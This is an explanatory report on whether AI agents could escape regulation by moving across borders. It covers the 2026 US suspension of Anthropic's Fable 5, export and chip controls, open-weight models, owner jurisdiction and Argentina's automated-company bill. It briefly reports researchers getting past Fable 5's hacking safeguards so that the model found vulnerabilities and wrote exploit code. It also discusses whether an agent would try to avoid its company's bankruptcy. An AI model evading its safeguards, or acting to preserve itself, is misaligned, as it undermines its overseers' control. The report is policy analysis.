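In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off a hosted model everywhere. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive security work.

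Three days later, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

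According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic objected that a narrow gap in the safeguards didn't justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

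Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to 9to5Mac, these included looking for security risks, working with the government on future releases and reporting malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

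Moving to another country would not have helped anyone who relied on Fable 5. An agent whose program ran in Singapore lost access just as one in Virginia did. Buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft made no difference either, since Anthropic had to restore access on those companies' platforms too.

But the order was a poor way to punish a particular agent. It cut off American customers it wasn't aimed at, and nobody accused the customers who lost access of breaking a rule. It also didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so many owners could have kept their agents working by switching to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. A government that wanted to stop one agent would do better to have the provider close that agent's account, if it could identify the account.

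*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An owner who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI's newest model could therefore have faced a similar restriction.

### Export rules for closed weights

The Fable 5 directive went beyond the usual idea of an export, since foreign customers had received only the model's answers. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had generally treated the remote use of computers as a service that its export rules didn't cover. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

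Sending the weights themselves abroad is much closer to an ordinary export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than almost any model had used at the time. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open ones, since restricting them would achieve little when people could already download a better model.

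The weights requirement never took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. This left American developers free to send closed weights to most countries without a licence. Older restrictions still applied to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and some military uses.

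Now that the June 2026 controls have also been lifted, an American developer can generally put a closed model in its own data center in Frankfurt without asking permission, but it can't count on this lasting. The Commerce Department imposed the Fable 5 controls by letter, with immediate effect, and could presumably restrict a transfer of weights the same way.

American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so they don't cover open weights. There is also little left to control once a developer has published a model. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told CNA about Large 4 that "it's impossible to contain access" after a release. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that release general-purpose models, but enforcing those duties against Mistral would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

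### Switching to an open model

The owner of a hosted agent can make it mobile by replacing the provider's model with an open one. This takes some work, because developers write an agent's instructions and tool connections for a particular model and have to retest them with a new one. The larger drawback is usually that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

Researchers often measure this gap by how long open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on average, using an index that combines many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Both estimates are about a year old, and newer models may have changed the gap.

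Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the agent's work. If a closed model could write convincing hotel reviews a year ago, an open model can almost certainly do it now, so the owner loses nothing by switching. An agent that sells the most difficult programming or research has more to lose, because competitors with newer models may complete tasks it can't.

An average lag can also hide large differences between tasks. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it gave the same work to other models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration of how to exploit one. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 had done nothing special. The task was also fairly easy, since even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration. The gap was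 probably wider on harder hacking tasks, because Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

Owners also have to choose among open models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing computer commands, Large 4 scored 41%, one point more than the Chinese model GLM-5.3. But Lautier reports that Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general index, and news.at notes that Chinese models lead that ranking. An owner who wants the most capable open model may therefore choose a Chinese one, and some customers may refuse to deal with an agent that uses it.

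The lag will stay short only if developers keep publishing strong models. Mistral or Moonshot could keep its next model closed, by choice or because its government insisted. Self-hosted agents would still work with the models they already had, but they would fall further behind as closed models improved, and some owners might return to a provider and accept its terms.

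## Chips, data centers and power

A self-hosted agent needs at most one server, so its owner can usually find server space for it abroad. But if a large share of the world's agents moved to the same country, they would soon use up its spare chips, and the rest would have to wait for someone to build more data centers there.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

Most of the world's AI compute (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI models) is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

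Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters gave similar results. As of May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing performance it covered was in the United States and 15% was in China, with marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. The Chinese figure is probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

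Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, usually on one site and connected by very fast links so that they can constantly exchange results. Inference can run on a single server, and often on older chips. A country can therefore have enough chips to host agents but too few to train the models they use.

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu mapped where the large cloud companies rent out AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their finding that a few countries form a "Compute North", with enough advanced chips to develop AI. A "Compute South" has chips suited mainly to running AI, and a "Compute Desert" has no meaningful capacity. An agent's owner could rent a server in the Compute South but would have to bring one to the Compute Desert.

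Companies can use many of the same chips for research and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving a larger share to research in 2024. Epoch's national shares don't separate the two uses, so an estimate of how many agents a country could host has to start from the country's total AI compute.

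Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are outside the United States. Replacing the 54% that Richardson and colleagues used with Epoch's 72% raises the share of the world's compute that could be subject to an American legal claim from about 76% to about 85% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.48). This result is approximate because the two sources measure capacity differently.

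The companies that train the leading models often rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch's middle estimates for the five largest AI developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. More than 60% of AI compute is therefore used for other work, such as recommending videos or serving cloud customers, and some of it could run open-weight agents.

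### How many agents could move at once

Suppose a country with permissive rules has 2% of the world's inference capacity and half of that is idle. These numbers are only illustrative. The share of the world's AI activity that could move there before prices rose would be:

share that can move = country's share of capacity × idle fraction ÷ fraction of world capacity in use

If nearly all the chips elsewhere are busy, the idle chips could take about 1% of total activity (0.02 × 0.5 ÷ 1). If only half the world's chips are busy, total activity is smaller and the same idle chips could take 2% of it.

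| | Illustrative country | Measured comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 2% | About 18% in all countries outside the United States and China |
| Amount of compute | 342,000 H100-equivalents | 17.1 million worldwide |
| Idle compute | 171,000 H100-equivalents | About 870,000 used by OpenAI for inference at the end of 2025 |
| Share of world activity that could move | 1% | Unknown, because cloud companies don't publish how many of their chips are idle |

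The idle chips would fill about 21,000 eight-chip servers. With enough memory, each server could run a model of about a trillion parameters and serve many agents at once, so the supply of chips would hardly limit the owners of 10,000 agents. But the country could take over only about a fifth of OpenAI's inference.

Once the idle chips were gone, a new arrival could get a server only by outbidding someone else. Amazon's 15% price increase for H200 servers in January 2026 suggests that spare chips were already scarce. The first owners to leave would move cheaply, and the rising price would discourage owners with less to gain.

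An enforcer that loses 1% of the agents it regulates can still influence the other 99%, but the first to leave may be the ones it most wanted to regulate. A group running scams might need only a few servers and could pay well for them, so a small country could host most of the world's scam agents without the capacity to host the world's ordinary agents.

### How quickly a country can add capacity

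Computing capacity is growing fast enough that AI work can shift between countries without anyone moving existing chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock of chips grows at the same rate, 60% of the compute running a year from now will be on chips not yet installed. A country with 2% of today's compute that attracted a tenth of the new chips would then have about 7% of the total.

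A company is much more mobile before it builds a data center than afterwards. In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon called the same problem with mines and oil wells an "obsolescing bargain". A government offers good terms to attract an investor, but once the investor has paid for something it can't move, the government can demand more. A country could likewise attract data centers with permissive rules, then tighten the rules after companies have built there.

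New data centers also take years to build. Construction of a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the cloud company Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, with about 618 megawatts of power. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio the six buildings would hold more than 550,000, well above the illustrative country's entire stock. A small country could therefore more than double its capacity with one such campus, but not in time for an owner who wants to leave this month.

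Electricity is often the hardest part to get. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) describes a queue of projects asking to connect to the Texas grid. Together they have requested more than five times the grid's record demand. Most of them will probably never be built. Kern quotes the chair of the state's utility commission, who expects that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and developers sometimes request connections in several places for one project. But the grid operator still has to work out which requests are real. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power, as Chevron is doing at a gas plant for Microsoft.

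The supply of chips is limited too. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. These chips also need a special kind of fast memory, almost all of which comes from three manufacturers. Prices of ordinary computer memory rose sharply in late 2025 and early 2026 as those manufacturers shifted production toward AI. A country that wanted to become a haven for agents would have to compete for chips with American cloud companies, which place enormous orders years ahead.

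### New York and Texas stop new data centers

In 2026 two American states stopped new data centers, mainly because residents objected to their use of electricity and water. On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the state will issue discretionary permits only for applications that were already complete. The moratorium will end once officials set environmental standards for new sites.

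Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes an industry executive who expects companies to choose states with friendlier rules, and a technology lobbyist who warns that they may build overseas. These are only predictions, some from people who oppose the moratorium. New York is also a weak test of them because it hadn't attracted the largest data centers, as The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow* points out.

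Texas had attracted data centers, but on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused a large group of grid connections. The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that on 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers until the grid operator had audited them. The regulator resumed its reviews on 16 November, before the grid operator had published its findings. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site.

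SpaceX waited for its permit and stayed in Texas. Eight weeks is a short delay for a project that takes years, and a new site would have needed its own land, permits and power. A longer freeze would better test whether companies would move, and Texas may soon have one. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

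By contrast, on 3 December President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits and limits lawsuits against construction projects. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that regulators will also require new data centers to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to produce their own. These measures may make it easier for companies to build in the United States despite opposition in some states.

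None of these moratoria shut down existing capacity. An agent running in a New York data center in July could stay there, and a moratorium gave its owner no new reason to move it. Stopping construction affects where future agents can run but is a poor way to control what existing agents do.

### Building data centers abroad

Anthropic's plans show how slowly even a rich company changes where its compute is. When it applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it had to tell investors that most of its data centers are in the United States, which exposes it to new regulations, moratoria and power failures there. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that Anthropic is expanding its network abroad to reduce these risks and its dependence on the United States.

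Anthropic warned investors that its other facilities might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A regulator that closed such a site could therefore interrupt many hosted agents at once, even if their owners lived in other countries.

Long contracts also tie Anthropic to its suppliers. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. Payments to SpaceXAI will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available. Anthropic expects that to happen in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites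 an earlier Reuters report, based on a confidential version of the filing, which said Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. It would have to pay about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity.

If Anthropic left an American data center early, it could end up paying for two data centers. Its contracts may let it use a supplier's sites in several countries, but the supplier would still need to have chips there. A sudden departure would therefore be expensive even if the government did nothing to prevent it.

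The Gulf has been one of the most attractive places outside the United States to build data centers, because energy is cheap and governments are eager to invest. In 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide growth of AI compute, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

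An owner who had moved an agent to the Gulf to avoid a regulator would have exposed it to the risk of military attack. Places with few rules aren't always dangerous, but an owner who also needs spare chips, reliable power and little risk of attack has far fewer countries to choose from than one who needs only permissive rules.

### American control over who gets chips

The export rules that would help stop a frontier AI company from leaving the United States also limit which countries can build data centers for others. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened these rules by requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The new rule exempts certain American-related buyers in the first five countries and preapproved ones in the Emirates.

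Someone might want to put a haven for agents in one of these countries. Lawfare's imaginary disinformation business, for example, leased its data center in Brazil. The exemptions probably make it easier for American cloud companies to expand in these countries than for local competitors. If so, an agent that moved there would be more likely to run on an American company's chips.

The rule also affects data centers in every other country. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the receiving data center will provide more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and some other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them.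 Sites that operate as one pool count together toward the limit.

One Chinese-owned agent on a rented server would be far below the limit. But the exporter must be able to find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't explain this, the Commerce Department will presume that the exporter knew the chips were going to a restricted use. Even if a government let agents run anonymously, a data center there that wanted the best American chips would still have to ask its customers who they are.

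The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's unused licence requirement for exporting closed model weights. The US government has therefore dropped a control on copying models abroad while tightening its control over the chips needed to run them.

A country would find it hard to avoid these rules by buying Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China also needs most of its chips at home.

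Smugglers can clearly move large numbers of chips across borders. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 4% of the world's. These figures don't include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. However, China has much more money and many more willing buyers than most countries that might want to host agents.

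### Tracking chips after they are sold

The United States may soon require manufacturers to know where their chips are. Under the proposed Chip Security Act, they could inspect data centers, collect sworn statements or have each chip report its location when it connects. Automatic reports would be the hardest to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

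A smuggler could try to make a chip report a false location. Researchers have proposed checking the location by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip in Shanghai can't respond to a server in Singapore fast enough to seem local.

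Nvidia, which supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, says little publicly about whether this would work. Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia's industry association had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that at the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology.

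Congress is considering the Chip Security Act alongside two other bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking and reports of suspected diversion |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Press American allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November the Senate had put all three bills into its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month after reports about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling. The latest version of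 the AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

None of the three had become law by 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%. His estimate may be optimistic because his group campaigns on AI security, but the leaders of both parties in the House have supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill.

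Location tracking would show that a chip was in Malaysia, but not whose agent was running on it. The bill also wouldn't let anyone switch the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, the United States might then be able to disable a data center without the host country's help. Countries that host agents might respond by looking harder for chips from other suppliers.

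### Models that need less hardware

These limits matter less if an agent can run on an ordinary computer. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks despite having nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this mainly by selecting and cleaning the training data more carefully. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 16 GB, which fits in the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

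It would also run fast enough to be useful. To produce each token, the card has to read all the model's weights from memory, so the maximum speed for one task is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

The RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 GB per second, which limits it to about 110 tokens per second. Even at half that speed, the card could produce more than four million tokens a day, which would probably be enough for a hotel-review agent.

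In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers may tune small models to do well on popular tests, so the gap could be wider on long or unfamiliar tasks. But this lag, like the one between open and closed models, matters little for agents that do simple work.

Smaller models also raise the capacity limit. If a new model did the same work with a tenth of the compute, the illustrative country's idle chips could handle ten times as much of that work, or up to 10% of today's AI activity. Companies would probably use some of the savings to run more agents or give them harder tasks. The most demanding agents would still need data centers.

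A gaming card is also much harder for a government to find than a data center, because people already own millions of these cards and a computer with one uses no more electricity than a heater. But running an agent at home hides it without moving it abroad. The owner's government can seize the computer if it finds it. To put the agent in another country, the owner has to send a computer there, rent one there or find someone there willing to run the agent.

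## The need for a human or corporate owner

An AI agent can fill in the order form for a rented server, but the contract binds the person or company that uses the agent. An agent that works openly therefore needs an owner, and the owner usually has a home, a nationality and some property. A state can use all three to put pressure on the owner, even when the agent runs on chips abroad.

### What the law needs a person for

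A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. Legal persons can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI agent can do none of these in its own name, but it can do much of the practical work for a legal person.

Contracts are the clearest example. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under this 1999 model law, two programs can form a binding contract even if no human has looked at the terms, but the parties are the people or companies using the programs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) likewise treats a program as an instrument of its user, so if the hotel-review agent rents a server, its owner owes the rent.

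Courts have taken a similar view of property. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register a copyright in a picture that listed his AI system as the sole author. The court noted that the Copyright Act assumes an author who can own property, can sign documents and has a limited lifespan. It left open whether people can claim copyright in works they make with AI.

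Banks generally have to identify a customer before opening an account, so an agent normally uses an account in its owner's name. Software can control cryptocurrency without a bank, but having the key to a wallet doesn't make an agent the legal owner of the money.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that the airline would pay a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate party responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

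Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else shares the blame. The statute doesn't help a victim who can't find the AI's owner.

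### How an owner ties an agent to a home state

Suppose the Singapore company has moved its hotel-review agent from Ireland to Norway. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there. A Singapore court can order the company to switch the agent off and can punish a director who defies the order. The court doesn't need Norway's help, because someone at the company can log in to the Norwegian server from Singapore.

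The United States has used this kind of power over data. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad.

A state can also give orders to citizens who have left. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, was living in France in the 1920s when he ignored subpoenas to testify in the Teapot Dome corruption cases. In 1932 the Supreme Court upheld fines totalling $60,000 against him. The United States could collect because Blackmer had left property behind. If he had taken everything to France, the court would still have had authority over him but little ability to enforce it.

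Owners can weaken their ties to a jurisdiction. Changing a company's registration is cheap, and many countries have firms that supply a local director for a fee. Such a director may know almost nothing about the agent and have no password to its server. A court can still threaten the director with penalties, but that may not get the agent switched off.

Foreign governments have the least power over an agent through its owner when the owner has no assets abroad and lives in a country that won't cooperate with them. American prosecutors have charged many Russian hackers who remain free in Russia. If one of them ran an agent on a server in Norway, the United States could ask Norway to seize the server, but that would give it no more power over the hacker. In that case, the owner's location protects the agent, and moving the software adds little protection.

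### American laws against AI personhood

At least four American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems, starting with Idaho in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and later Tennessee. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. Legislators were apparently also concerned about lawsuits on behalf of rivers.

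North Dakota and Tennessee exclude AI from the legal definition of a person. Utah forbids government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. The ban on recognition could matter if another country granted personhood first.

A company can still let an agent run its business, because the company is the legal person and the agent is something it uses. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Even then, a human manager could approve whatever the agent proposed, and the state would find it hard to tell how much the human had contributed.

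These laws keep agents dependent on their owners, which helps enforcers only when there is an owner to find.

### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's government has proposed the opposite approach. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The current law dates from 1972, and El Cronista explains that it does not provide for a company without people behind it, either directly or through other companies.

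Article 14 of the bill creates the "automated company". MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the definition, which covers a company of any type in the law that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Under the article, the company is also liable with its own assets for damage its algorithms or agents cause to others.

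That definition is about staff and does not abolish shareholders, so an automated company could be an ordinary share company whose owners have hired nobody. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), however, describes the bill as letting AI agents own and operate a company with no shareholders. Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026) reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators that automated companies would be subject to all the liability rules for share companies.

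The liability clause is also similar to ordinary company law. A share company normally pays its debts from its own assets, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Article 14 would apply the same limit to harm done by an agent. However, a company without employees has fewer people whom a victim or prosecutor could hold personally responsible.

A separate chapter creates a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO runs at least partly through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed rules automatically and run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Members can hold their shares as digital tokens. MDZ notes that a company that uses such technology only for record-keeping or administration doesn't qualify.

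The DAO is the more autonomous of the two forms, but the bill requires three kinds of human involvement in it:

| Person | Task | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Manages the DAO and signs for it; the public registry records the appointment | Answers for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers and breaches of the law |
| Promoter | Sets the DAO up | Answers without limit for obligations taken on during formation |
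| Compliance officer, where money-laundering rules apply | Oversees compliance with those rules | Makes sure the DAO follows them |

The promoter's liability "without limit" for those early obligations ends once the DAO is properly registered, so it protects victims less than the phrase suggests. If the DAO's software harms someone a year after registration, the victim must seek compensation from the DAO's assets or show that the representative did something wrong.

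The bill would also make it hard to own a DAO anonymously. The founding document would have to explain how the software will ensure that only people with verified identities can acquire or transfer shares. Later changing the software to remove those checks would be a ground for dissolving the DAO. Regulators could demand information about how the software works, but would need a court order for the parts protected as trade secrets or intellectual property.

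An Argentine DAO would therefore do little to hide its owner, but it would suit one who is willing to be identified and wants to limit what a court can take.

### Milei's case and Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of gap in liability that company law is meant to prevent. President Javier Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with limited liability. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire, The Next Web reports. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Harari and wrote that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop.

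Milei answered on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that legal personality lets an organisation own assets and brings its legal relationships together in one place. He wrote that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, victims have even more need of assets to claim. If an AI cheated him, he would rather sue a company with assets than have nobody to sue.

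Milei also rejected the comparison with the Dutch East India Company, which had an army and could sign treaties because the Dutch state had given it those powers. An automated company would have neither power, and a court could dissolve it or seize its assets. He responded to the fear that AIs would exploit loopholes by pointing out that humans do too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud.

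His argument about assets is strong when the alternative is an agent with no owner, but most agents have one. If a person in Buenos Aires runs an agent under their own name and it cheats someone, the victim may be able to claim the person's savings and house. If the same person first puts the agent in an automated company with $1,000, the victim may be able to claim only the $1,000. Ordinary companies already allow this, but the bill would extend it to businesses in which nobody makes the daily decisions.

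The two men also disagreed about punishment. According to Milei, Harari argued that an AI would behave recklessly because nobody can imprison it, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei thought these claims contradicted each other, because an AI that feared bankruptcy so much should be more careful than a human executive.

Both claims about bankruptcy assume that an agent's survival depends on its company's, but bankruptcy needn't destroy the agent's model. If the model has open weights, anyone can download it and run it for a new company the next day. Whether an agent would try to avoid bankruptcy also depends on its training and instructions. Bankruptcy is more likely to deter the shareholders, who lose what they put in.

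### Where the bill stands

The Senate's General Legislation Committee held its first two hearings on the bill on 23 June and 11 August. At the second, Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies registry in Buenos Aires, said that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from all responsibility, according to La Nación's *Senado*. The head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit said the bill would preserve the controls on money laundering. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, argued that founders were leaving Argentina because Delaware's laws suited them better, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*.

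Other critics focused on automated companies. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor warned senators that the law can't assign blame without an identifiable human. It also reports that Argentina's main industrial association asked senators to drop both new forms. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reports that more than 30 civil society groups made the same request in a letter.

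By 20 August the government had conceded the main point. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that an automated company would need someone responsible for it. Bullrich spoke of physical people, but El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes the responsible party as a human or a legal person. If a legal person is enough, one company could be responsible for another, and a victim might have to follow a chain of companies to find a human. A separate bill from the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, calls for identifiable human responsibility.

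The Senate bill was on hold at the end of September. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) reports that the companies registry meanwhile introduced some of the bill's less disputed parts by resolution, such as allowing founders to contribute cryptocurrency as capital. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists the eleven items the government then chose for the extraordinary session of Congress from 1 to 31 December, and the bill is not among them. Unless the government adds it, senators probably won't vote on it before the ordinary session opens in March 2027.

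### Would other countries recognise an automated company?

A company registered in Argentina would often need legal standing elsewhere. It might have to sue a customer in Spain, rent an office in Texas or open a bank account in Brazil. Countries usually recognise each other's companies, but they can refuse.

American courts generally accept that a company exists if it was validly formed under another country's law. They also apply that law to its internal affairs, as they do for companies from other American states. But a foreign company that does regular business in a state has to register there and name a local agent to receive legal papers. Until it registers, the state's courts usually won't hear lawsuits it brings.

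An Argentine automated company could argue that Utah's ban on recognising personhood in an AI does not apply to it, because the legal person is the company and not its software. That argument would be convincing for a share company with human shareholders, but less so for one that software both owned and ran.

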